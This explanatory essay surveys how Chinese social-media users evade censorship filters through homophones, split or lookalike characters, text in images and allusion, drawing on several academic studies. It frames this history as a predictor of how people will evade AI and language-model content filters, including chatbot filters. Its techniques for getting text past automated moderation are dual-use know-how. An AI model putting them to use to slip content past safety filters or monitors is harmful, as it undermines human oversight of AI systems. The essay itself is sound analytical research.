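# Chinese censorship-evading wordplay and what it predicts about evading AI content filters

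## How Chinese platforms filter posts, and how AI filters differ

Censorship software checks much of what people write on Chinese social media, often before anyone else can read it. For about two decades, users have gotten around it by swapping a banned word for one that sounds the same, splitting a character into its parts, putting text inside a picture, or alluding to a forbidden subject through a joke that only some readers know. The term "disguised writing" here covers all four methods.

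For most of this history, users have been trying to get past keyword filters, programs that block or hold any post containing a listed string of characters. Platforms are now adding large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can check a whole passage against a written rule. How much the history of evading keyword filters predicts about evading these models depends largely on when in the moderation process the software runs and what it can compare.

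### Who does the censoring

The Chinese state writes the censorship rules, and companies do most of the enforcement. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since March 2020, list eleven kinds of illegal content that platforms may not spread. Some are fairly definite, such as disclosing state secrets, while others, such as harming "the honor or interests of the State", could cover a great deal. Platforms must run systems for reviewing posts and comments and employ staff in proportion to their size. When they find illegal content, they must act immediately, keep a record and report it to the authorities. Regulators can fine platforms that fail to stop or remove banned information. Under the law in force since January 2026, the fine can reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases,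 as Jiang (2025) reported in *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision*.

The provisions do not list forbidden words or require particular software. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the outcome as a market. The Communist Party sets the limits of speech and in effect "deputises" companies to police their own users. The largest firms (Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance) build their own moderation tools and also sell them to smaller companies. China therefore has no single filter, and wording that one site blocks may get through on another.

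### What happens to a post

*Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) gives an unusually detailed account of the process. The three political scientists set up their own discussion forum inside China. They bought a web address, rented server space, acquired one of the country's most popular forum programs, and asked support staff how to censor in line with government requirements. Nobody outside the team could use the forum. In a separate experiment between April and July 2013, they wrote 1,200 posts by hand, submitted them through accounts on 100 existing sites, and checked from computers inside and outside China which posts appeared and which vanished.

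Suppose a user on one of those sites submits a post praising a new policy against corruption. Software instantly decides, usually by keyword matching, whether to publish the post or hold it for review. If the keyword list includes "corruption", the post goes into a queue, and the user typically gets a notice that it is awaiting review. A human censor reads it, usually within a day or two, and publishes or deletes it. If the software publishes the post immediately, a censor may still read it within about 24 hours and take it down. The site may also block the user's account based on this post and earlier ones, which prevents any further posts.

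Sites vary widely in how much automatic review they use. The team's forum software had none by default, but the owner could add it by keyword, type of user, internet address or section of the forum, and could hold every post during chosen hours. Of the 100 existing sites, 66 held at least some posts automatically. Those sites held 40% of all the team's submissions for review, and 63% of the held posts, or roughly a quarter of everything the team submitted, never appeared.

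Government-run sites held the most and private sites the least. King and colleagues say this is because an employee of a government site could lose their job over one missed post, whereas a private site wants as much material as possible to attract users.

Posts about ongoing protests and other events with a potential for collective action were some 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. Almost all of that difference came from human readers rather than the automatic keyword stage. The support staff recommended hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, the team estimated that Chinese internet firms employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

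Disguised writing first has to get past the automatic check. A post that gets through stays public for perhaps a day, or longer if the human reader also misses the reference.

The 2013 figures describe an older generation of software, though the basic sequence of machine first and human second has survived. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, writes that the major platforms have since adopted AI tools that scan text, photos and video in real time, with people making the final judgement in unclear cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, so not a neutral source, but Ryan and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from company documents and from 100 job advertisements for content reviewers posted in 2025. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low for office work in a Chinese city. Besides reading posts,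 reviewers had to report the software's mistakes and flag new slang and coded political references so that engineers could adjust the models.

### Three kinds of filter

The oldest kind is the keyword filter, which searches each post for exact matches to a blocklist of words and word combinations. It ignores what the post is about, so praise for an anti-corruption drive and an accusation of corruption both match the entry "corruption". A writer can evade the filter by changing one character of a banned word, until somebody notices the new spelling and adds it to the blocklist.

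To infer which keywords were on such lists, King and colleagues took each word in their held posts and compared its frequency there with the number of published posts that contained it. Words with a high ratio were probably on a list. They later obtained a real list, dated April 2013, that a software provider offered to its clients. It contained every keyword they had inferred, except those tied to events after that date.

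A classifier is a program that learns to sort posts into categories such as allowed and forbidden, without using a blocklist. Engineers give it many thousands of posts that reviewers have labelled, and it adjusts its internal weights until its labels mostly match theirs. A simple version gives each word or short sequence of characters a weight, then adds up the weights in a post. A post that mentions a village, the police and unpaid compensation may then score high even though none of those words would be on a blocklist. The classifier outputs a probability, and the operator decides what to do at each level. Baidu's commercial moderation platform, as Ryan and colleagues describe it, uses probability thresholds to block a post, limit its spread or send it to human reviewers.

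A classifier can catch a post that avoids every banned word if the rest of the post resembles previously forbidden ones. It is weaker against new terms, because a term doesn't help it identify forbidden posts until reviewers have labelled enough posts containing that term. This is one reason companies ask reviewers to look out for slang.

LLM moderation uses a large language model to judge whether a text or image breaks a rule. The model has already learned from a large amount of general writing, so the operator can write the rule in ordinary language and give it to the model with the post. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked Chinese dataset containing 133,000 pieces of content and prompts that instruct a language model on how to classify and rank sensitive material.

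A preliminary program splits the text into tokens from a fixed inventory before the model processes it. In Chinese, a token may be a common word of two or more characters, a single character or, for a rare character, a fragment of the code computers use to store it. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then adjusts each list over many layers of calculation based on the other tokens in the passage. The word "apple" therefore ends up with different numbers in a sentence about telephones than in one about pies. Because the model uses context in this way, it can sometimes identify what an unfamiliar expression stands for even when nobody has listed or labelled it.

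Tokens don't encode a character's sound or shape, though. A text-only model can learn how a character is pronounced or drawn only indirectly, from training text such as dictionaries, language lessons and jokes. Many newer models also accept images, which gives them another source of information about a character's shape.

Platforms can combine the three. Keyword lists were still in use in 2025 alongside newer systems, according to Ryan and colleagues, and they now also run on text extracted from images and on transcripts of speech. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities in Beijing directed platforms to upgrade their review systems to detect new variants of banned material. The order was part of a campaign against AI-made fakes and vulgar content, so the "variants" may not be puns, but the same review systems also handle puns.

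### Two ways to be wrong

A false negative is a forbidden post that the filter lets through, and a false positive is an innocent post that it flags or blocks. When forbidden posts are rare, even a fairly accurate filter can flag mostly innocent posts. For example, if 20 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and a filter flags 15 of them along with 35 innocent posts, it has made 5 false negatives and 35 false positives. It has missed a quarter of the forbidden posts. It has flagged under 4% of the 980 innocent posts, but these make up 70% of the posts a human reviewer has to read.

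Writers disguise their words to produce false negatives. The obvious countermeasure is to add the disguises to the list or lower the threshold, but this tends to produce false positives because the substitute is often an everyday word. Keyword filters made many of these mistakes even when nobody was disguising anything. The post praising the anti-corruption policy is an example of a real pattern. King and colleagues found that, on that topic, the sites held back more posts supporting the government than criticising it, apparently because the supportive posts used the word "corruption" more often.

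### Sound and shape in Chinese

People disguise words in every language, but two features of Chinese make it unusually easy. One is its small number of syllables. Standard Mandarin has about 400, or roughly 1,300 counting tones, while an educated reader knows several thousand characters, nearly all of them one syllable long. Many characters therefore share a pronunciation. The *Cihai*, a large dictionary, lists 149 characters pronounced *yì*. This causes little trouble in ordinary reading, because modern words average about two syllables and context resolves most of the remaining ambiguity. Most people also type Chinese by entering the sound and picking the character from a menu, so choosing a same-sounding substitute rarely takes more than an extra keystroke or two.

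The other feature is that most characters are made of smaller parts, which also appear in other characters. The character 好, "good", puts 女, "woman", beside 子, "child". If someone writes the two parts as separate characters, a reader can recombine them at a glance. A computer stores 好, 女 and 子 under three separate codes, which don't show that 好 is made of the other two.

The pen name of the novelist Shen Yanbing shows both features. He called himself Mao Dun, written 茅盾, which sounds exactly like 矛盾, "contradiction", and differs in writing only by the grass radical on top of the first character. The name is said to express his disillusionment with the ruling Nationalist party after the Shanghai massacre of 1927, so this kind of political wordplay is much older than the internet.

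A keyword filter searching for 矛盾 ("contradiction") would miss 茅盾 (a novelist's name). Changing one letter of a long English word leaves most of the string intact, but replacing one character here changes half the word. A classifier would also miss it unless its training examples included the name. A language model receives different characters too, but its training data very probably included both words many times, and it can use the rest of the sentence to tell which one is meant. This case is easy because the pun is about a century old and well documented. With a new pun, the model has only the surrounding text and whatever it has learned about the sound and shape of characters.

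### Three views of what the record predicts

The disagreement about AI filters starts from that last case and extends from social media to chatbot filters, which check what a user sends to an AI assistant or what the assistant replies. One view, which Law shares, is that users invent new wording faster than any filter can learn it, so language models will have to keep catching up, much as the keyword filters did. A second is that language models defeat wordplay because they interpret meaning, and a disguise that other people can understand must leave enough meaning for a model to detect. The third is that detection was never the most important part of censorship, since a censor who delays most posts and punishes some writers can tolerate an imperfect filter.

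## Four ways of writing around a filter: sound, shape, image and allusion

Whether a language model can recover a disguised meaning depends partly on what the disguise leaves in the post. Homophone substitution replaces the banned characters with others that sound similar. Character splitting breaks a character into parts but keeps its look. An image of text keeps every word but stores it as pixels instead of characters. An allusion may keep none of the original wording, so readers must already know what it refers to.

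### Sound

In 2004 the Communist Party under Hu Jintao announced that it would build a "harmonious society". Officials later cited harmony as a reason for censoring the internet, and users began to say, sarcastically, that censors had "harmonised" a deleted post. The Chinese word is 和谐, or *héxié* in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. When platforms started filtering that word, users replaced it with 河蟹 (*héxiè*), "river crab". The two words share no characters, and in speech they differ only in the tone of the second syllable.

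A blocklist entry for 和谐 doesn't match 河蟹, so the post is published immediately. Readers can recover the meaning only if they know how the words sound and notice that one doesn't fit. A complaint that somebody "river-crabbed" a post is odd enough to make most Mandarin speakers say it aloud. A human censor who reads the post later will understand it just as quickly.

The grass mud horse, 草泥马 (*cǎonímǎ*), appeared in early 2009 in a hoax entry on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that its users write. The animal was supposedly a species of alpaca. Its name has the same consonants and vowels as 肏你妈 (*cào nǐ mā*), "fuck your mother", but all three tones are different. Users made songs, cartoons and a mock nature documentary about the animal, whose habitat was being invaded by river crabs. One music video got 1.4 million hits in three months. In March an internet administrator warned forum managers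 not to promote the creature, because the matter had become political. After a government directive at the end of the month, censors removed most of the essays and blog posts about it.

A pun can also be looser than this. In July 2022, customers of several failed rural banks in Henan province were protesting because they couldn't withdraw their savings, and Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, was heavily censoring the subject. Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* describes users replacing 河南 (*Hénán*) with 荷兰 (*Hélán*), "the Netherlands". The two names differ by one consonant, and speakers of many southern dialects don't distinguish *n* from *l*. Nick Hu, a graduate student writing in the *Taipei Times* that month, gives one of the slogans as "Save the depositors of Dutch banks".

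Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, then became "Amsterdam", and bank deposits became "tulips". Neither sounds like the word it replaces, so readers could work them out only after solving the first pun.

The Chinese words for "rice bunny", 米兔 (*mǐtù*), sound like the English "me too". World Economic Forum (2018) describes Chinese women using the hashtag #RiceBunny to expose sexual harassment, often with emojis of a rice bowl and a rabbit's head. When the emojis appear alone, a reader has to name each picture in Chinese, then hear the result as English. Zeng, in *#MeToo as Connective Action*, analysed more than 36,000 online articles from 2018 about the campaign and found 48 separate allegations of harassment or violence. A campaign that large needs a stable hashtag so that people can find each other's posts, but a censor can also easily find that hashtag and add it to a blocklist.

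Censors have mostly dealt with puns one at a time. By 2014, according to research by Jason Q. Ng that Language Log cites, they had blocked 64 terms for the Tiananmen massacre of 4 June 1989, which Chinese speakers call 六四, "six-four". The terms included 陆肆, the same two numbers in the formal characters used on cheques, and "liu四", which spells "six" in pinyin and writes "four" as a character.

A program can also catch many puns at once by converting both the post and the blocklist to pinyin without tones. River crab and harmony then both become "hexie". This method would also catch the grass mud horse, but it would miss "tulips", and it would catch "Dutch banks" only if the program treated *n* and *l* as the same letter. Weibo announced a general campaign against homophones and deliberate misspellings on 13 July 2022, the same week as the "Dutch banks" posts. It promised to "refine the keyword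 identification model" and asked users to report offenders, but didn't explain how the model worked.

Listing each substitute in a filter produces false positives. An entry for 荷兰 would also hold up posts about Dutch football. When writers have to switch to a new substitute, fewer readers may understand it. Some users eventually replaced "river crab" with 水产 (*shuǐchǎn*), "aquatic product", which makes sense only to people who already know about the crab.

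### Shape

Like 好, the character 强 (*qiáng*), "strong", splits in two, into 弓, "bow", and 虽, "although". The reader needs no inside knowledge, because 弓虽 looks like a slightly wide version of the original. The trick works best on characters whose parts already stand side by side, because writing stacked parts side by side changes the look much more.

Character splitting is probably easier to counter with a list than punning is. A character has only a few sensible splits, so a program can generate them from a table of components before anyone uses them. The split forms also rarely turn up by accident, though a writer could occasionally produce one in a phrase like 弓虽旧, "although the bow is old".

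A writer can also swap a character for one that looks similar instead of splitting it. "Democracy", 民主 (*mínzhǔ*), becomes 氏王, "clan king", and "freedom", 自由 (*zìyóu*), becomes 目田, "eye field". The second swap only removes the small stroke at the top of each character. The Paris Review mentions a poem declaring clan king and eye field unstoppable, which got past the censors. The poem was uploaded as an image, so a program would have had to extract the text and then work out which words the lookalikes replaced.

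The older "Martian" script, 火星文 (*huǒxīngwén*), applies such changes to almost every character in a passage. It began among young online gamers in Taiwan and became popular with mainland teenagers around 2008. A writer might add strokes or components to a character, replace it with a rare one that contains it, or borrow a symbol from Japanese. For example, 发哨子的人, "the one who handed out the whistles", becomes 潑哨ふ哋亾. The first character contains 發, the traditional form of 发. The second is unchanged, and the third is a Japanese letter that looks vaguely like 子. The fourth contains 地, which can be pronounced the same way as 的, and the last contains 人, "person".

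Fluent readers of Chinese get used to Martian quickly, while a keyword filter misses nearly every word. Most people who write long passages in it paste ordinary text into a conversion website, and at least one such site replaces each character with a fixed variant. A censor with the same conversion table can reverse the substitution. Even without the table, a censor can easily flag a page full of rarely used characters.

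### Text inside pictures

A screenshot of a banned paragraph shows every banned word as it is normally written, so anyone who can read the original can read the screenshot. A keyword filter misses the words because an image file stores the colour of each pixel, not character codes that the filter can search.

The countermeasure is optical character recognition, in which a program finds shapes in a picture that look like writing and converts each into a character. If the conversion succeeds, the existing blocklist works without additions, so users have tried to make the conversion fail. According to an early 2020 post by the WeChat account Dunes Workshop, itself a picture of text, users first posted screenshots, then turned them by 90 or 180 degrees, because readers could turn their phones but early recognition programs had trouble with text that wasn't upright. Censorship systems then began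 scanning each picture in all four orientations, and users responded by drawing irregular, half-transparent marks across the words. According to the post, the marked pictures got past most of the programs and stayed up until a person deleted them.

People can read rotated text almost as easily as upright text, but the marks make words harder for people to read too. Even when a picture is clear, nobody can find its words with an ordinary text search. Platforms can also recognise copies of a picture they have already banned, even if they cannot read the text in it.

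Voice messages, like screenshots, avoid text filters, because the words are in a recording. *Relay activism and the flows of contentious publicness on WeChat*, a study of the Ai Fen case discussed below, notes that WeChat users have put sensitive news in audio because audio is harder to censor. To catch such messages, platforms now run keyword lists on speech transcripts.

### Allusion

May has 31 days, so the thirty-fifth of May is the fourth of June. In *The Spirit of May 35th*, the novelist Yu Hua (2011) explained to foreign readers that people in China used this imaginary date to commemorate the Tiananmen killings online, where censors had banned references to the real one. Similarly, his novel *Brothers*, which touches on things indirectly, was published in mainland China, but his non-fiction book *China in Ten Words* couldn't be.

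The date "May Thirty-Fifth" contains no banned word in any spelling, so converting it to pinyin or comparing shapes wouldn't help a filter catch it. But it is a fixed phrase, so a censor who learns what it means can add it to a blocklist in seconds. China Digital Times' *Word of the Week* records that Weibo blocked even the number 35 from search results in June 2013, and blocked "May Thirty-Fifth" in late May 2014. Language Log's *Banned in Beijing* lists "anniversary", "pay respects", "viiv" (the Roman numerals for six and four) and "today" among the terms blocked for the 25th anniversary that year. No site could block "today" all year, but the censors accepted a huge number of false positives for the short period when they expected people to use the code most.

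Winnie the Pooh became a coded way to refer to Xi Jinping after users in 2013 put a photograph of Xi walking with Barack Obama next to a drawing of Pooh walking with Tigger. More such pairs followed. A picture of the bear by itself shows nothing forbidden, and viewers understand the reference only if they have seen or heard about the earlier comparison. In July 2017 Weibo was rejecting comments containing the bear's Chinese name, 小熊维尼, which presumably also blocked some remarks about the cartoon.

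People can trigger such a filter without knowing the reference. China Digital Times, in its *sensitive words* pages, describes students who typed "200 jin of dumplings" (about 100 kilograms), an obscure insult for Xi, and thought they had found a bug in WeChat when the app automatically hid the phrase.

The blank sheets of November 2022 were an extreme form of allusion. After a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against the pandemic lockdowns, which many blamed for the deaths. Protesters held up empty sheets of A4 paper, and sympathisers posted white squares online. In Shanghai some people also led alpacas through the streets, recalling the grass mud horse of 2009.

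A blank sheet of paper has no text to extract and no sound or shape to compare. Its meaning depended entirely on the situation, because everyone present knew which words the protesters couldn't safely write. Online discussion of the protests was easier to filter because it used words, and Weibo blocked the hashtag "white paper exercise" within days. A program could also learn to flag photographs of people holding blank paper, but it would also flag many ordinary photographs taken in classrooms and offices.

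### The Ai Fen interview

In March 2020 WeChat users tried nearly all of these methods on a single article about Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019 Ai had circled the words "SARS coronavirus" on a patient's test report and sent a photograph of it to another doctor. The picture spread among the city's doctors. Police disciplined eight people for passing it on, and the hospital reprimanded Ai for spreading rumours. One of the eight, the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, died of Covid-19 on 7 February 2020.

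The magazine *Renwu* ("People") published "The One Who Handed Out the Whistles", an interview with Ai, on WeChat on Tuesday 10 March, the day Xi visited Wuhan. According to Quartz, the article disappeared from the magazine's account within hours. By Wednesday dozens of accounts were reposting it in other forms, as the South China Morning Post's *Censored coronavirus news shows up again as emoji* reported. Some used images and PDFs. Others wrote the text backwards or in Martian script, emojis, braille, Morse code or Sindarin, a language J.R.R. Tolkien invented for his elves.

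Readers needed very different skills and tools to read these versions. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) describes one in pinyin with tone marks, which a literate Mandarin speaker can read slowly without help. Another was in Korean, for readers to paste into translation software, and a third was a series of QR codes, one per paragraph, which readers could scan with just a phone. One WeChat post explained the history of the telegram in China, where each character had a four-digit number, and then gave a long list of numbers. To read the article, people had to look up each number in the old code book or find a converter.

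Some versions lost the original wording. One English version, which looks at least partly machine-translated, gave Ai's name as "Affin" and the title as "whistler", which obscured Ai's claim to have only handed the whistle to others, not blown it.

The best figures come from *Relay activism and the flows of contentious publicness on WeChat*, which combined a count of articles with screenshots that one of the researchers collected while taking part. It puts the number of versions at over 100 and points to a WeChat collection of 108. That is a minimum, since censors probably removed others before anyone saved them. A search for Ai's name and two forms of the title found 15,806 articles from WeChat public accounts between 10 and 20 March, including copies, mentions and commentary. The researchers checked about 1,600 and judged 81% to be directly about the affair, which would imply about 12,800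 in total. Because the search used ordinary Chinese keywords, it would have missed any version that disguised all of them.

Posting peaked between 11 and 13 March, while censors deleted one version after another. From 15 March the authorities eased off, and users could share the article again. The study calls this a temporary victory for the users. The timing is consistent with that, but officials may have had other reasons to relent, and the discussion was already moving on to the hospital's Party secretary, whom the government removed in August. The moment was also unusual because censors hadn't shut down all discussion of the virus and much of the country was looking for news about it.

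Participants called the reposting a relay, after a party game in which players pass a flower around while somebody drums. Volunteers had saved the original text on GitHub, a code-sharing site that China hadn't blocked, so if any version was lost, somebody could make another from the original in minutes.

Few readers could have learned anything from many of the versions. Very few people read oracle bone script, the earliest known form of Chinese writing, and an article in DNA code is unreadable without its key. ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower* called the efforts "more protest art than anything else" and raised the concern that they would end up as training data for algorithms. But a reader who had heard about the deleted interview could recognise an illegible post as another copy of it. For that reader, the script alluded to the text instead of conveying it, rather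 like the blank sheets two years later.

### Coinages from 2025 and 2026

New allusions keep appearing, though it isn't always clear what they mean or why a platform removed them. On 5 October 2026, a user of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, posted a video titled "68 and its two demon neighbours", with three figures labelled 67, 68 and 69. According to Radio Free Asia's *抖音数字梗疑指四通桥 评论区遭封视频下架* (2026), someone commented that nobody had mentioned the one with a 4 in it, and 1,670 people liked the comment. Another user pleaded in reply not to make everyone lose Douyin. Several others asked what it meant.

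The most obvious reading is 64, for 4 June. Radio Free Asia, which is funded by the US government, leans towards a reference to Sitong Bridge in Beijing, whose name begins with 四, "four". A lone protester, Peng Lifa, hung banners there on 13 October 2022 calling for Xi's removal, and the fourth anniversary of his protest was a week away.

The comments soon stopped displaying. The person who posted the video complained that the comment section had disappeared while they were out for a meal. By 7 October an activist account on X reported that neither the video nor the poster's account came up in searches. By then the video had about 23,000 likes. Radio Free Asia found no evidence that its maker had meant anything political, and couldn't establish why Douyin acted.

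If the joke was the reason, the case lasted two days at most, and it shows how hard it is to blocklist this kind of allusion. "One with a 4" could refer to a bus. The comment made sense only under that video, and even there some readers didn't understand it. Douyin could remove it by hiding the whole discussion, but a blocklist entry would have been nearly useless.

The video blogger Hu Chenfeng used "Apple" as an adjective for anything expensive and well made, including people and universities, and "Android" for the inferior alternative. Platforms removed his accounts in September 2025. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* infers the reason from a blog post by the Zhejiang provincial Party committee, which criticised vloggers for dividing society into classes and singled out the two brand names. Hu may not have been trying to evade anything,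 but platforms could not block the word "Apple" without also blocking ordinary posts about iPhones, so it was simpler to remove his accounts.

### Puns with nothing to hide

A lot of Chinese wordplay isn't meant to evade censors. Teenagers used Martian script to fit in with each other and set themselves apart from their parents, and by one account they dropped an expression as soon as the general public understood it. By 2006 the script was familiar enough in Taiwan that the university entrance exam asked students to interpret some, though the examiners abandoned such questions after complaints. The grass mud horse did get an obscenity past filters, but people didn't need to make a spoof nature documentary about it just to swear. Most of the fun was in mocking the censors with something that looked like a children's cartoon.

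State television broadcast a similar pun nationwide on 16 February 2026. A song in its Lunar New Year gala repeated the word 踏马 (*tàmǎ*), a festive phrase for the Year of the Horse that sounds nearly the same as 他妈 (*tā mā*), a common curse. In an essay in China Heritage's *Seeds of Fire* (2026), the writer Wang Liuyuan interprets the delighted reaction as a release of frustration over jobs and housing, though this is one writer's reading of online comments. Broadcasters had approved every line, so the pun didn't evade a keyword filter. Wang also notes that someone who does mean a pun politically can insist it was only a joke.

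Chinese students abroad use 报吃 (*bàochī*) in restaurant reviews to mean 不好吃 (*bù hǎochī*), "not tasty", because *bù hǎo* merges into *bào* when spoken fast. Sina's *留学生“报吃”暗号登顶热搜7744条评论背后* (2026), a self-published post, treats this and similar codes as a way for compatriots to recognise each other through shared memories of television sketches, school rhymes and nursery songs. No Chinese censor checks those review sites, so the code is presumably meant to keep restaurant owners from understanding the reviews.

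For *I know it's sensitive*, Ye and Zhao (2023) interviewed 22 Weibo users and identified eight ways of recoding words, which they sorted into two strategies, "evading detection" and "expanding interpretability". They also found apolitical uses. Disguises that began as a response to censorship were feeding into ordinary slang and memes. A moderation system that treats every pun as a warning sign will therefore flag many apolitical posts.

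The table compares how the four tactics work against a keyword filter.

| Tactic | What the filter misses | What readers must know | How easily a censor can list the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: 河蟹 for 和谐 | A similar pronunciation in different characters | How the words sound, and usually the topic; for rice bunny, some English | Easily, one pun at a time, but the substitute is often an everyday word |
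| Shape: 弓虽 for 强 | A similar look under different character codes | How to read Chinese; for Martian script, a little practice | Very easily for splits, which a program can generate in advance and which rarely occur by accident |
| Image: a rotated screenshot | All the words, until software extracts them | Nothing beyond the original text | No new entry needed if extraction works; listing doesn't help if it fails |
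| Allusion: May 35th, a blank sheet | A meaning that no part of the post spells out | The event, person or earlier joke | Easily for a fixed phrase such as "May 35th"; hardly at all for "one with a 4" or an empty page |

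## The view that users find new wording faster than filters can learn it

Censors can block most disguises once somebody notices them, but by then users may have moved on to new ones. Law expects this to continue even with AI, arguing that "the ingenuity of human expression can still outpace the seemingly superior machine" and that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". Law's example is the blank sheets of paper of 2022, to which the government was slow to react.

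### The case for the view

The argument starts from the number of possible wordings. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, counted 12,166 different characters in a sample of Weibo posts but only 419 syllables, ignoring tones. That is about 29 characters per syllable, so a typical two-character word has roughly 29 × 29, or 841, spellings that sound nearly the same. Many use rare characters, but a writer needs only one that readers can follow. A filter that converted all text to pinyin would catch all 841, but it would also catch every harmless phrase that sounds the same.

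Readers also have context that the filter lacks. Chen, Zhang and Wilson (2013) mention in *Tweeting Under Pressure* that some Weibo users called Xi Jinping 储君 (*chǔjūn*), "crown prince". When the term appears in a comment under a post about Xi, readers can tell whom it refers to, but a filter that checks each comment separately has only the old-fashioned title to work from.

Finally, one user can think up a new pun to replace a blocked word in seconds, while the censor has to notice it, work out what it means, consider how many innocent posts it would match, and update the list. Law adds that heavy censorship leaves less dissent to train software on, so platforms will keep needing human reviewers. The cost of these reviewers could become a problem if the economy slows, or if unrest produces many new slogans at once.

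These points partly conflict. A new pun takes its inventor almost no effort, but every reader has to work out what it means, and some won't manage.

Law also advises Chinese citizens to write as plainly as possible on Western platforms, so that the government can't collect their coded wording and train its software on it. This advice makes sense only if filters can learn coded wording from examples, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast they learn. Censors sometimes react quickly. In September 2025 a live broadcast picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who then joked to a colleague about "immortality", an everyday four-character phrase in Chinese. The message appeared on the sender's computer, disappeared from their phone and never reached the colleague.

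### An experiment with 608 deleted posts

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether a computer could produce homophones faster than Weibo could block them. Programs could already decode some well-known nicknames, so the team wanted a disguise that would change every time. For 政府 (*zhèngfǔ*, "government"), their program combined characters pronounced *zheng* and *fu* in any tone, ranked the combinations by how common the characters were, and picked one of the top 20 at random. Most of the results were meaningless, but their characters were common and also appear side by side in innocent posts.

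The team took 4,441 posts from Freeweibo, a site that republishes what Weibo deletes. They couldn't see Weibo's blocklist, so they inferred 422 sensitive keywords. Some were popular searches on Freeweibo, and the others were expressions much more typical of the deleted posts than of 11.7 million ordinary ones. They then chose 608 deleted posts, one for each combination of keywords. They used 12 new accounts to submit each post twice, once as written and once with homophones, and checked every minute for 48 hours which posts were visible.

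| | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually, with the account still open | 31 | 177 |
| Average time before individual removal | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |
| Visible at first but gone after 48 hours, for any reason | 226 | 239 |

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues emphasise that, among posts that were removed, the disguised ones lasted three times as long. The extra two and a half hours could matter a lot on a site where users can repost something within minutes. Slightly more of the disguised posts also became visible in the first place (95% against 91%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

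After two days, however, the disguise had made almost no difference, as about 41% of the visible posts in each group had disappeared. This is roughly what the two-stage process described earlier would produce, since human censors can read homophones.

The threefold figure is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only posts that Weibo removed one at a time. Of the 226 originals that disappeared, 195 did so in some other way, presumably when Weibo blocked or froze their accounts, as it did to six of the 12. Only 62 disguised posts disappeared that way. The 1.3-hour average therefore covers just 14% of the lost originals, while the 3.94-hour average covers 74% of the lost disguised posts. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues don't report how long the other 195 originals lasted. If it was more than a few hours, the gap could shrink or even reverse.

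Weibo also wasn't trying very hard to suppress these posts. It had deleted all the original posts before, yet more than half of the undisguised copies were still up after two days. The team suggests two reasons, and both seem plausible. The copies came from new accounts with no followers, whereas popular accounts had written the originals, and many of the topics were old news by then. Weibo was more likely to remove either version if the original post was more recent. It blocked only seven undisguised and ten disguised posts at the moment of posting, so the homophones had little instant filtering to evade. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well homophones would work for a well-known user writing about a current scandal.

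### What readers understood

To test whether people could still read the posts, the team hired 22 native speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Three of them read each disguised post. For 605 of the 608 posts, at least two of the three reported no difficulty understanding the post.

That high figure comes from readers who had been told that homophones had replaced some of the words, a hint that people scrolling through Weibo don't get. Readers also said they had understood much more often than they could recover the original words. They identified all the keywords in only 30% of readings, and at least half of them in 60%.

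These readers, though, had a harder task than the posts' original audience, because they saw isolated posts, some of them years old, by people they didn't follow. Two of the three posts that confused most readers were about news from 2013, and the program had replaced all the important keywords in them. Followers reading them at the time might well have understood them anyway. I think this is decent support for the claim that readers can get the gist of a homophone post when they know the subject, but weak support for anything stronger.

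### What it would cost the censor

Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues also estimated how much work their program would make for Weibo. On average, a homophone for a given keyword appeared by chance in 5,510 of the 11.7 million ordinary posts. Users were writing about 100 million posts a day, so each keyword would produce roughly 47,000 innocent matches daily. For all 422 keywords, that makes nearly 20 million matches, equal to a fifth of all posts. Blocking them all automatically would have annoyed many users.

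Weibo could have had people check the matches instead. A fast reader gets through about 50 posts a minute, so checking 47,000 posts would take a little over 15 hours a day for each keyword. If anything, this estimate is too low, because 47,000 is the average for one of a keyword's 20 homophones, and the program could pick any of them. Checking all 20 would mean reading about 940,000 posts a day, which would take more than 300 hours.

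But the total is limited, because nobody needs to check the same post separately for every keyword. At 50 posts a minute, reading all 100 million posts takes about 33,000 hours, or roughly 4,200 people working eight-hour shifts. The true number would be higher, since few people can judge a post every 1.2 seconds all day. Still, ChinaFile's *‘Survival Comes First’* (2025) puts the number of censors at Chinese internet firms in the tens of thousands, as King and colleagues did for 2013. Random homophones would have been expensive for Weibo, but a company under enough government pressure could probably have paid for the extra checking. It could also have avoided most of the work by checking only posts that were starting to spread.

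### How Weibo users changed their wording

Real users don't choose homophones at random. Chen, Zhang and Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, followed 280,250 Weibo users for 44 days in spring 2013. One group of about 3,000 was mostly celebrities, and the rest had commented on posts by seven politically active celebrities. The team collected 36.5 million posts and about 800 million comments. Using software that grouped words that tend to occur together, they identified 36 topics that matched news events, and they added one more by hand. Two native speakers looked for newly invented substitutes and found them in 11 of the 37 topics.

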